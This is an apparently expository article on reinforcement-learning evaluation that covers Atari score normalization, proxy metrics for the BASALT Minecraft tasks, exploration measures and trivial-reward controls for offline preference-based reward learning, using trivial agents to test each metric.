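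The last two accounts cannot both be right, so it would be unwise to attribute the 0 in Video Pinball to the 2015 paper just because later papers cite it for the table. More importantly, the literature describes the people who set the "human level" on this benchmark as anything from beginners to professionals, and a reader needs to know which they were to interpret a score of 100%.

Lu and colleagues were still using these values in 2026. They studied agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and train partly inside it. They froze each agent's finished world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and measured how much worse the new policy did in the real game. To compare games, they divided the difference by (human − random). Their 26 games do not include Video Pinball, Tennis or Double Dunk, so the worst entries don't affect their results.

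Their scores do reveal a different weakness, that the random agent is often a poor zero point. In Lu and colleagues' reproductions, two of the original agents, DreamerV3 and TWISTER, scored 0 in Freeway, and a third, STORM, scored 0.2. The human-normalized score places all three at about 0%, level with random play, but Const and Perturb both scored far higher in 2013. In Private Eye, none of the four agents that Lu and colleagues tested scored above 100, whereas Perturb had scored 1,947. These agents trained on only 100,000 steps of real play, and each result comes from a single training run, so it isn't surprising that some of them failed. Still, a scale that starts at the random agent hides how far they scored below trivial agents.

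### Ranges based on trivial agents or on other algorithms

The human-normalized score is one case of a more general formula:

normalized score = (score − low) / (high − low)

Researchers can choose other values for the two ends. Bellemare and colleagues considered several, and each makes some comparisons clearer and others impossible.

One way to normalize game scores is to set 0 at the lowest score among the 37 trivial agents and 1 at the highest. On this baseline-set scale, any score above 1 beats every trivial agent. In Freeway, the best learning agent from 2013 scored 19.1, which is about 0.85 on the baseline-set scale. At least one trivial agent therefore did better, even though the learning agent's human-normalized score of 65% looks like solid progress. In Tennis, no learning agent scores above 1 on the baseline-set scale.

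A scale based only on trivial agents doesn't show how far an agent is from competent play. It also produces very large scores when all the trivial agents do badly. In Zaxxon, the best of them scored 2 points, so a learning agent with 3,365 points gets a normalized score of nearly 1,700, even though its human-normalized score would be only 36%. That agent used a set of visual features called LSH, and this one game made LSH look far better on average than the other methods. Random, Const and Perturb all scored 0 in Venture. Unless some other fixed action scored below 0, the range is zero and the formula divides by zero.

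Bellemare and colleagues suggest that researchers could add human scores to the set, but they caution that people often play without trying to maximize the score and bring knowledge of the world that a general-purpose agent lacks.

Another choice is to use the lowest and highest scores among the algorithms under comparison. This inter-algorithm scale always runs from 0 to 1, so no single game can dominate an average. The drawback is that the best algorithm always gets a 1, even if all of them did badly. In Venture, the best learning agent gets a 1 for scoring 66, while the human value in the later table is 1,187.5. Small differences can also fill the entire scale. In Tennis, one learning agent scored −0.2 and the other four scored −0.1, so one gets about 0 and the rest get about 1, although none of them was really playing. With only two algorithms, the scale shows which one did better in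 each game but not by how much.

Bellemare and colleagues recommend using the inter-algorithm scale only alongside others. That seems right, since this scale removes the information a trivial agent is meant to provide.

### World records

Toromanoff and colleagues propose keeping the random agent at the bottom of the scale and putting the human world record at the top. They found records for 58 of 61 Atari games on the video game record site Twin Galaxies. On the usual human-normalized scale, the records have a median of about 4,400%, compared with roughly 200% for Rainbow. Rainbow's median falls to 4.2% when the records define 100%, and it beats the record in only two games.

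Most of the problem cases from the 2013 comparison disappear on this scale. The constant agent in Centipede drops from 145% to 1.1%, and the random agent in Atlantis from 125% to 0.2%. In Video Pinball, the record is over 89 million, so it makes little difference whether the random agent's score is 0 or 20,021. This confirms that the human reference was weak in these three games. Robotank is a partial exception, because the record is 76 and a constant action still gets 20%.

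A wider range also makes averages less erratic. DiCE, the algorithm that Xiao and colleagues propose, has a mean human-normalized score of 6,457%, well above Agent57's 4,764%. More than half of DiCE's mean comes from James Bond, where the random and human scores are only 274 points apart and DiCE gets 207,082%. Without this game, its mean would be 2,874%. Toromanoff and colleagues cap each game at 200% of the record when they compute a mean, and by that method Agent57 is ahead, at 76% to DiCE's 50%.

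A world record is an odd standard for ordinary competence because it is the best result from many attempts by many people, while an agent's score is usually an average. The record therefore benefits from selection, as the best score among many random guessers would. On a scale set by the record, an agent that plays as well as a keen amateur may get 3%, the same as one that plays badly in a game with a low record.

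Records also depend on how long people play. Toromanoff and colleagues note that players set them over several hours, and that in easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. An agent limited to 30 minutes could not match such a record however well it played. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore let episodes run for up to 100 hours and end them earlier only after five minutes without reward. Under otherwise identical rules, removing the 30-minute limit raises Rainbow's mean score from 17% to 25%.

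Double Dunk and Tennis are among the three games without a registered record, so Toromanoff and colleagues leave them out of the comparison. Xiao and colleagues keep them and enter 21 as the record for both. Rainbow's score of 0 in Tennis then counts as 53%, and its −0.3 in Double Dunk counts as 46%. A higher upper reference score reduces the credit for not playing, but can't remove it while the lower one comes from the random agent, which loses nearly every point. Using the no-op agent as the zero point would remove the credit, but a score of 0 would still beat a narrow loss by an agent that tries to play. Fixing that requires a different measure of play.

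## Testing behaviour measures when a task has no score

When a task has no built-in score, researchers have to measure behaviour, such as how far an agent moved or how many different things it saw, or ask people to judge the result. Trivial agents can test these measures too. A few lines of arithmetic can often approximate a trivial agent's score, which can rule out a measure early, although only a real run would reveal a bug in the code.

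### The BASALT tasks and their proxies

Milani and colleagues took their four Minecraft tasks from a contest called BASALT, short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed the contest and chose tasks for which they expected a reward function to be hard to write. The tasks are:

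- FindCave: find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it.
- MakeWaterfall: build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and take a picture.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the local style without harming the village, then give a short tour.

The agent sees only the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse, 20 steps a second. It ends each episode by pressing Escape, and in MakeWaterfall the view at that moment counts as the picture.

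Milani and colleagues use episode length as a proxy for difficulty in their dataset of human play. They also estimate distance travelled by counting the steps in which a movement key is pressed, and blocks placed by counting right clicks. They reason that an agent that stands still is unlikely to find a cave, and one that places no blocks is unlikely to have built a house. They suggest that movement per step might work better than total movement.

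### What a random agent would score

The figures in this part are calculations from the published controls and time limits, not results from running an agent. MineRL's *General Information*, a guide to the software that connects agents to Minecraft, lists every key as a separate on/off choice. A random agent that samples each key independently therefore has a one-half chance of pressing it on any step. With four movement keys (forward, back, left and right), the chance of pressing at least one is

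1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94%

| Task | Time limit in steps | Average human episode in steps | Random agent's movement steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 3,600 | 1,200 | 3,375 |
| MakeWaterfall | 6,000 | 1,680 | 5,625 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 6,000 | 2,380 | 5,625 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 14,400 | 7,820 | 13,500 |

A person's movement steps cannot exceed their total steps, so the random agent beats the human average in all four tasks even if people moved at every step.

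The random agent does this without travelling far. Opposite keys cancel, so only 75% of its steps move the character, and the direction keeps changing. After 3,600 steps, the character would typically be about √2,700 ≈ 52 steps' worth of walking from where it began. A person who walked straight ahead for the average human episode would cover 1,200 steps' worth.

Right clicks fail by an even wider margin. People click about 180 times while building a house. If every step with the button down counts as a click, the random agent reaches 180 in 360 steps, or 18 seconds. If a click counts only when the button was up on the previous step, the chance per step is 1/4 and the agent takes 36 seconds. By the time limit it has made between 3,600 and 7,200 clicks. In MakeWaterfall it would make at least 1,500, although the starting inventory that MineRL lists has only 20 blocks of cobblestone and a bucket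 of water to place.

Movement per step doesn't fix the problem. The random agent gets 94% in every task. A constant agent that holds down the forward key gets 100%, even if it spends the whole episode walking into a tree, so no agent can score above the floor.

These results depend on how movement is counted. If jumping, sneaking and sprinting are included, the random agent's share rises from 94% to 99%. The agent would also probably spend a good part of each episode in the inventory menu, where pressing the movement keys does nothing but still adds to a count of key presses.

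The Escape key matters far more, because an agent that samples it like any other key has a one-half chance of ending the episode on each step, so its episodes last two steps on average. Its totals for movement and clicks would be close to zero, and both proxies would seem to pass the test. MineRL's *Hello World*, a tutorial that builds a random agent for FindCave, switches Escape off to keep episodes from ending early. Movement per step would fail the test whether Escape is on or off.

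Milani and colleagues suggest that an agent whose episodes last about as long as people's may be behaving better, though they call this "clearly not definitive". A no-op agent is not enough to test this measure, because it runs until time is up and so looks bad, as it should. But an agent that stands still for 1,200 steps and then presses Escape to end the episode would match the human average in FindCave exactly.

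The dataset's success label has a similar weakness. An episode counts as a success if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. People succeeded 95% of the time by this definition, but an agent that presses Escape on the first step would succeed 100% of the time. The label makes sense for paid players who were told to quit when they finished, but it still mislabels some of their episodes. One FindCave episode ended in under two seconds, probably through a misclick, and in 67 others the player found a cave but did not press Escape.

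The movement and click counts can still serve as warnings, which is close to what Milani and colleagues intended. A count near zero is good evidence that an agent isn't doing the task, but a high count is no evidence that it is.

Another option is to check automatically for specific achievements. *MineExplorer* (2026), a newer Minecraft benchmark, uses rules to detect milestones. To check the rules, annotators watch videos of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting each task, decide whether it completed each subtask, and compare their verdict with the automatic one. Adding a random agent to this check would be useful, since it may trigger rules in ways that a capable agent never does.

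### Human judgment as the metric

The BASALT organizers relied on human judges for the final ranking. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in the 2022 contest. A judge watched videos of two agents that had started in the same place in the same world, then chose the better one or called a draw. Judges needed a strong record on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to pass a quiz on Minecraft, and had to explain each choice in writing. After the organizers threw out 417 poor answers, 3,049 comparisons from 65 judges remained.

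TrueSkill, a rating system for games, turned these comparisons into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill along with a measure of uncertainty, and updates both after each comparison. An upset changes the estimates more than an expected win does. The organizers then rescaled the estimates x within each task:

normalized rating = (x − mean) / max(standard deviation, 1)

The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents small, noisy differences from looking large when all the agents in a task are about equally good. A rating of 0 is the average for this group of agents, so it doesn't correspond to any particular level of success.

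Averaged over the four tasks, both human experts were above 2 and the random agent was at −1.35. The results by task also cover the leading teams' trained agents:

| Task | Lower-rated human | Best team | Lowest of the 11 leading teams | Random agent | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1.94 | 0.56 | −0.57 | −1.80 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.76 | −1.29 | 31% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2.46 | 0.28 | −0.45 | −1.14 | 44% |
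| BuildVillageHouse | 2.28 | 1.11 | −0.52 | −1.16 | 44% |

In every task the random agent is well below the trained agents, which are well below the people. This is a stronger result than separating the random agent only from people, because researchers mostly want to compare trained agents. The frequent draws in the two building tasks suggest that judges found those agents harder to tell apart. In the 2021 contest, 80% of comparisons ended in a draw, although the organizers note that they also recruited their judges differently that year.

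Judges also answered more specific questions, such as which player chose a better location for the house. Milani and colleagues recommend checking that these answers are sensible by using the random agent, which should score poorly on every question except the one about causing the least harm. An agent may avoid doing damage simply because it achieves nothing.

A no-op agent would probably need a second exception. One question in BuildVillageHouse asks which player was better at removing unnecessary blocks "or never placing unnecessary blocks", and an agent that places no blocks does this perfectly. A random agent would not expose the problem because it clicks constantly. None of the dataset's 17 agents is a no-op agent, so nobody has tested this with the dataset's judges.

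The designers did close some similar loopholes. Judges must answer no when asked whether an empty pen contains only one type of animal. If neither player made a waterfall, judges must call a draw on which player took the better waterfall picture.

Human judgment is expensive. The 2022 evaluation took 273 hours of work and cost almost $15,000. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares agents that carry out tasks on websites, tested whether models could judge instead. It used two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. On 25 tasks, each model chose between the first agent, the second agent and a tie. GPT-4o agreed with the original human verdict 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%.

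A judge that picks among the three answers at random would agree about 33% of the time, and one that always gives the most common answer would do at least as well. GPT-4o's agreement fell to 48% when it saw only the animated recordings of the agents' screens. With 25 tasks, the random judge's result has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so 48% is not clearly better than guessing. Agreement rose to 79% when GPT-4o saw only the text record of what the agents did.

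### Measures of exploration

Researchers have also proposed general measures that need neither a task nor a judge. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) studied three of them in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*. All three are intrinsic objectives, which researchers can calculate from an agent's own experience and use as a reward in any environment.

Input entropy measures how varied the agent's observations are. If p(x) is the share of time the agent spends seeing image x, then

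input entropy = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

It is zero for an agent that always sees the same image, and high for one that divides its time evenly among many.

Information gain measures how much the agent's experience reveals about the rules of its environment. The calculation starts from complete ignorance about which image will follow each combination of image and action, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains after all the agent's experience:

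information gain = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

Matusch and colleagues use a version that counts each transition only the first time it occurs, because the environments are nearly deterministic and the agent learns little from a repeat.

Empowerment measures the agent's influence over what it sees next. It is the mutual information between the action a and the next image x′, given the current image x:

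empowerment = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unpredictable the agent's action is from the current image alone, and the second is how unpredictable it remains once the next image is also known. If the actions have no visible effect, the two terms are equal and empowerment is zero.

Matusch and colleagues wanted to know whether these measures track human-like behaviour. They defined human similarity as the overlap between the images that an agent saw and those that human players saw:

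human similarity = images seen by both / images seen by either

The study used three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a Minecraft task in which the agent collects wood. It compared a no-op agent, a random agent and five agents that learned. PPO, a standard algorithm, trained on the task reward. ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, each trained once with the task reward and once without. Minecraft runs slowly, so the researchers left out both versions of ICM there, leaving 26 combinations of agent and environment. Each agent ran for 100 million frames in the Atari games and 12 million in Minecraft.

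To make the counting feasible, the researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four brightness levels. They then calculated correlations across agents. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
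| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues concluded that input entropy and information gain reflect human-like behaviour better than task reward does. They recommended using intrinsic objectives to design agents that behave like human players.

### Where the random agent came first

In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest information gain and the highest input entropy, at 16.2 compared with 15.4 for PPO in second place. Matusch and colleagues suggest this is because moving the camera at random produces many different images. MineRL allows the camera to turn by up to 180 degrees in a single step, so an agent can see a lot without going anywhere. An agent trained to maximise input entropy might therefore learn to spin on the spot.

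None of the trained agents was competent at this task. PPO and the random agent both collected 0.0012 units of reward per step, and RND with the task reward collected 0.0011. A skilled player might therefore have reached higher entropy than the random agent, but the result still shows that high entropy does not require skill.

In Breakout the random agent had the highest empowerment, at 0.4039, just above ICM without the task reward, at 0.4028. Matusch and colleagues point out that almost every action in Breakout moves the paddle, so even random actions have a visible effect. The formula also favours random behaviour. Empowerment cannot exceed H(a | x), which is largest when the agent picks its actions uniformly at random. An expert that always takes the same action when it sees the same image has H(a | x) = 0, so its empowerment is zero, the same as the no-op agent's.

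Human similarity, the standard used to judge the other measures, also does not consistently rank the random agent below trained agents. Matusch and colleagues write that outside Minecraft the random agent was substantially less similar to people than the other agents were, excluding the no-op agent. Their table of values supports this only for Breakout. In Seaquest, the random agent has a similarity of 0.0031 and PPO only 0.0015, although PPO earned about five times as much reward. The random agent also scores higher than ICM without the task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, and it ties with two of the three trained agents in Minecraft.

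The similarity between agents and humans may be low partly because there is much less human data. The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames per Atari game, compared with 100 million for each agent. If an agent sees 10 million different images and the human players saw 200,000, their similarity cannot be higher than 2%, however well the agent imitates people. Comparing one human player with another would show what a good score looks like.

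### How one trivial agent can create a correlation

The no-op agent had the lowest human similarity and the lowest input entropy in all four environments. In Minecraft, its entropy was about 11 standard deviations below the average of the other four agents, and its similarity was about 7 below.

A single point that far out can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose m agents show no correlation at all between two measures, and one more agent is d standard deviations below their average on both. The correlation for all m + 1 agents is then

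r = d² / (d² + m + 1)

With six ordinary agents, the correlation is 25/32, or about 0.78, when d = 5 and 0.93 when d = 10, but in both cases the measures are useless for ranking those six agents.

Recalculating the correlations from the published values without the no-op agent shows how much that agent contributed to them. The table gives the correlation between input entropy and human similarity.

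| Environment | With the no-op agent, as published | Without the no-op agent, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Minecraft | 0.89 | −0.61 |

The Minecraft figure of −0.61 is very uncertain. It comes from only four agents, and three of them have the same published similarity, 0.00003, which is rounded to one digit. Depending on the exact values, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35, which is still far below 0.89. Matusch and colleagues describe the correlations within single environments as exploratory because they rest on so few agents.

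Their main result pools all 26 combinations, and it changes too. The published overall correlations equal the average of the four environments, weighted by the number of agents. The same calculation without the no-op agent gives:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity, all agents | Without the no-op agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.24 |
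| Empowerment | 0.66 | −0.16 |

Task reward is now ahead of all three intrinsic objectives. Without Minecraft and its coarse rounding, the order is the same but the gap is smaller, with task reward at 0.57, input entropy and information gain both at 0.49, and empowerment at −0.29.

The data are not enough to tell whether task reward or input entropy is the better guide to human-like behaviour. With 22 data points, correlations of 0.29 and 0.62 are not clearly different. Part of the reward's advantage also comes from one trained agent, RND with the task reward, which earned four times as much as any other agent in Montezuma's Revenge. Without that agent and the no-op agent, the correlations in that game are 0.45 for reward and 0.33 for entropy. The data do support the narrower claim that input entropy distinguishes an agent that does nothing from one that does something.

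Trivial agents are still worth including. Matusch and colleagues included the no-op and random agents to cover a wide range of behaviour, and both exposed something useful. But a single correlation over all the agents doesn't show whether a measure ranks the non-trivial agents correctly or only separates them from the trivial ones. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting the correlation with and without the trivial agents.

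The same problem occurs in machine translation, where researchers judge automatic metrics by their correlation with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined a 2019 evaluation that included 22 English–German translation systems, two of them outliers. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings across all 22 systems, but −0.01 without the outliers. BLEU, the most widely used metric, looked almost as good as the neural metric ESIM when all the systems were included, with a correlation of 0.97 compared with 0.99. Without the outliers, BLEU dropped to 0.81 and ESIM to 0.93.

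An outlier can also make a correlation too low. In the English–Russian evaluation, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor system and had a correlation of −0.77, compared with 0.13 when that system was excluded. In such cases, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without the outlier, because misjudging a terrible system is a real error.

They propose a rule for finding outliers from the human scores s alone:

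z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

A system is an outlier if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses medians because an extreme system would distort the mean and standard deviation.

When applied to human similarity, this rule picks out the no-op agent in all three Atari games. It also picks out two trained agents, PPO in Seaquest and RND with the task reward in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minecraft, the rounded values make the denominator zero. With so few agents, it is better to decide which ones are trivial before the analysis. A no-op agent is easy to identify in advance, unlike an unusually bad translation system.

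Another solution is to calculate the correlations among people only. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 adults and 26 children who played Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers counted how many of the game's achievements, such as collecting materials or building tools, each player unlocked and compared this count with versions of the same three intrinsic objectives.

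Input entropy and empowerment both rose with the players' achievement scores, but information gain did not correlate consistently with those scores. This is probably because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Information gain was also just as high for children as for adults, although the adults explored better on most of the scores.

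These correlations include no trivial agents, so such agents cannot inflate them. Differences in playing time still could, because players were free to stop early, and those who played longer had more time both to unlock achievements and to accumulate entropy and empowerment.

Lidayan and colleagues compared the players with a random agent that took no action on 47.5% of steps, so that it acted about as often as people did. Any difference between the agent's scores and the players' would then reflect which actions they chose, not how many they took.

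## Trivial rewards as a test of offline reward-learning benchmarks

Running a trivial agent tests a metric, but it can't show whether a trained agent learned anything from its reward. To test that, researchers retrain the agent on a trivial reward and score it with the same metric. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts in the environment during training. The test matters most there because, if the recordings are good enough, the reward may have little effect on the policy.

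Researchers often use offline learning to compare methods of reward learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. People, or a script standing in for them, look at pairs of short recorded segments and pick the better one.
2. A model learns a reward function that predicts these choices.
3. The learned function assigns a reward to every step of the recordings.
4. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled recordings, and the researchers score that policy with the task's true reward.

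The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the total learned rewards of two segments, then

probability of preferring B = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

so a segment whose total is one point higher should win about 73% of the time.

A high score in the last step is evidence that a method learned a good reward only if a policy trained on a trivial reward scores much lower. Suppose training on the true reward leads to a score of 97 and training on a reward of zero everywhere leads to 95. A score of 96 is then almost no evidence that the method learned a good reward.

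### How much a trivial reward costs

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked how common this is in D4RL, a popular collection of recorded datasets. They tabulate 17 tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated robots that should move forward as fast as possible, Maze2D has a ball that must reach a target, Flow is a traffic simulation, and Kitchen has a robot arm that moves household objects. In the Hopper and HalfCheetah datasets, the rest of the name describes the policy that was recorded: "random" for untrained, "medium" for partly trained and "expert" for fully trained.

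For each task, the researchers trained policies on the true reward, on zero everywhere, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They also scored a random policy. Each result for a trained policy is an average over three training runs. They summarize the loss as a degradation percentage:

degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst) × 100%

In the table, "true" is the score after training on the true reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three scores. The table shows seven of the tasks, with Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR) as the offline algorithm.

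| Task | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | 4,096.0 | 2.5% |
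| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 1,152.1 | 0.0% |

In Maze2D-umaze, the average reward gives the best score of the three and the random policy gives the worst, so the degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9, or about 87%. In Flow-merge, the random policy beats both policies trained on trivial rewards, so its score is used as the best one, and the degradation is 43.3 / 75.1, or 57.7%. In Hopper-medium, the constant reward led to a higher score than the true reward, which would make the numerator negative, so the formula sets it to zero.

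Shin and colleagues set the threshold at 20% and kept the first five tasks in the table for their later experiments. The other 12, including all five Hopper datasets, did not reach it.

Some of these results are fragile. HalfCheetah-random is very close to the cutoff, at 59.3 / 296.8 = 19.98%. The Kitchen scores are given to only one decimal place, and putting them into the formula gives 0% for Kitchen-complete. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 0.333 and 0.25 would give exactly 25%. But the discrepancy for Kitchen-mixed, which the researchers left out, can't be due to rounding. Its listed degradation is 16.7%, but the constant reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, which gives 0% however the scores were rounded, so one of the listed numbers must be wrong.

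Three training runs are also too few to measure small differences reliably. In HalfCheetah-medium-expert, the two trivial rewards led to scores of 401.7 and 560.5, a gap of 159 points. The true reward beat the better of them by only 109 points, which is smaller than that gap, so the listed degradation of 11.4% could easily be noise.

### Learned rewards next to constant ones

Shin and colleagues then tested five ways of learning a reward from a small number of comparisons, and reported results for both the tasks they had kept and those they had rejected. They scaled scores so that the random policy gets 0 and the policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Converting the trivial rewards' scores to the same scale shows what the control adds.

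| Task | Better trivial reward | Five reward-learning methods, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | −11.5 | 44.4 to 86.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80.0 | 84.4 to 113.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 97.5 | 94.4 to 103.0 |
| Hopper-medium | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 |

The maze results are good evidence that the methods learned something. A small study with people also supports this: when six volunteers supplied the preferences for Maze2D-medium, the best method got a raw score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and at most 34.5 for a trivial one.

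In Hopper-medium, all five methods did worse than a constant reward, including one whose score of 93.6 makes it look as if it had recovered nearly all of the true reward. HalfCheetah-random was listed as a suitable task, but a reward of zero already gets 80% of the way from the random policy to the true-reward policy, so the weakest method's score of 84.4 is much less impressive than it looks.

### The percentage depends on the formula and the algorithm

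*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) had reported the same scores with a different formula, which divided the loss by the absolute value of the true score. HalfCheetah-random had the highest degradation, 539.1%, because its true score of 11.0 is close to zero. Maze2D-umaze had 45.9% and Flow-merge 27.0%. The researchers used a threshold of 25% and kept the same five tasks, with Kitchen-complete exactly at the limit.

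The 2023 formula is better because adding the same number of points to every policy's score doesn't change its result. If HalfCheetah gave every policy 300 extra points, the 2021 percentage would drop from 539% to 19%, while the 2023 percentage would stay at 20%.

The offline algorithm matters more than the formula. Shin and colleagues ran three other algorithms, BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but used the older formula for them. The table below applies the 2023 formula to all four.

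| Task | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| Maze2D-medium | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |
| Flow-merge-random | 58% | 94% | 0% | 37% |
| Kitchen-complete | 25% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20% | <1% | <1% | 96% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |

Only Maze2D-umaze exceeds 20% with every algorithm. HalfCheetah-medium-replay, which the researchers rejected, would be a good test for anyone using CQL. A list of suitable datasets is therefore valid only for the algorithm used to produce it.

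A degradation of 0% can also mean that an algorithm did well without the true reward, or that it did badly even with it. BEAR gets 0% in Maze2D-medium because it failed to learn from any reward. Its score with the true reward was 18.6, well below the random policy's 44.8. Shin and colleagues conclude that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. BEAR's results in HalfCheetah-expert support this, with scores of 11,269 for the constant reward and 11,329 for the true one. But on the same dataset, AWR scored only 511 with the constant reward and 468 with the true one. Both AWR policies were poor, so AWR's 0% is little evidence about expert data.

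### Why a policy can do well without a reward

The simplest explanation is imitation. AWR trains a policy to copy recorded actions, but gives each action a weight:

weight = exp((return that followed − expected return) / β)

The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour actions that turned out better than expected. If every reward is zero, both returns are zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1. The algorithm then copies all the recorded actions with equal weight, which is behavioural cloning. If the recordings come from an expert, the copy should be roughly as good as the expert.

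A nonzero constant reward gives the same result as long as all recordings from a given state last equally long. If some end early, their returns differ even though every step has the same reward. A positive constant then gives more weight to actions that came before long continuations, and a negative one to actions that came before short ones. Shin and colleagues point out that the end of an episode therefore reveals information about the task, which is also a problem for agents that imitate experts online.

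Imitation can't explain policies that do much better than the recordings. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found many of these. They trained around 16,000 agents, including those for tuning, and replaced the true reward with three wrong ones:

- zero at every step
- a random number between 0 and 1 at every step
- the true reward with its sign reversed

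The negated reward carries information about the task, all of it misleading, so it isn't a trivial reward. The main experiments covered five offline algorithms, 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

On D4RL's normalized scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The recordings in the Hopper-medium dataset average 44.3. The algorithm ATAC scored 84.8 when trained with the true reward, and it scored higher with all three wrong rewards: 94.0 with zeros, 92.3 with random numbers and 91.5 with the negated reward. These three wrong-reward scores are also far above the 53.3 reached by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

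### Pessimism and the survival instinct

Li and colleagues trace this result to a common safeguard in offline algorithms. A fixed dataset covers only some situations and actions. An algorithm that estimates the value of the rest will sometimes overestimate it, and the policy will then favor whatever was overestimated. To prevent this, designers make the algorithm pessimistic, so it assigns low values to anything the data don't cover.

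Low values also spread backwards, so an action gets a low value if it leads to a situation that the data covers but the next steps from there leave the data. The policy therefore learns to choose actions that keep it within the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

Suppose an algorithm values any uncovered situation at −200 and has a discount factor of 0.99. The figures are invented.

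| Reward in the data | Value of staying within the data forever | Value of leaving after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 0 | −181 |
| −1 at every step | −100 | −190 |

When all rewards are zero, only the pessimistic value makes one action better than another. Staying is still better when every step gives a reward of −1, but only because the penalty for leaving is large enough. If uncovered situations were worth −50 instead, leaving after 10 steps would be worth about −55, and the policy would learn to leave.

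In formal terms, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximize the return under the given reward, subject to never leaving the data

Offline RL with zero rewards differs from cloning because it accounts for what happens after each action. A cloned policy copies each recorded action, including the ones that led to a fall several steps later. In Hopper-medium, the recordings last 457 steps on average, cloned policies stay upright for 541, and ATAC with zero rewards stays upright for 999.7 out of a maximum of 1,000.

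### Data that favour good behaviour

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so also perform the task well. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. To define its degree, they take the worst policy that approximately solves the constrained problem under any of the wrong rewards. If that policy's true return is ε below the best possible, the degree of bias is 1/ε.

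Expert recordings have this property almost by construction, because the only way to stay among an expert's states and actions is to act like the expert. Recordings by weaker policies can have it too. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are those in which it kept hopping, which also have the highest returns. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. In Hopper-medium, a recording's return is almost proportional to its length.

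A small grid containing a key (+1) and some lava (−1) illustrates the idea. Recorded episodes that touch the lava end early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm learns to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, but behavioural cloning on the same data fails.

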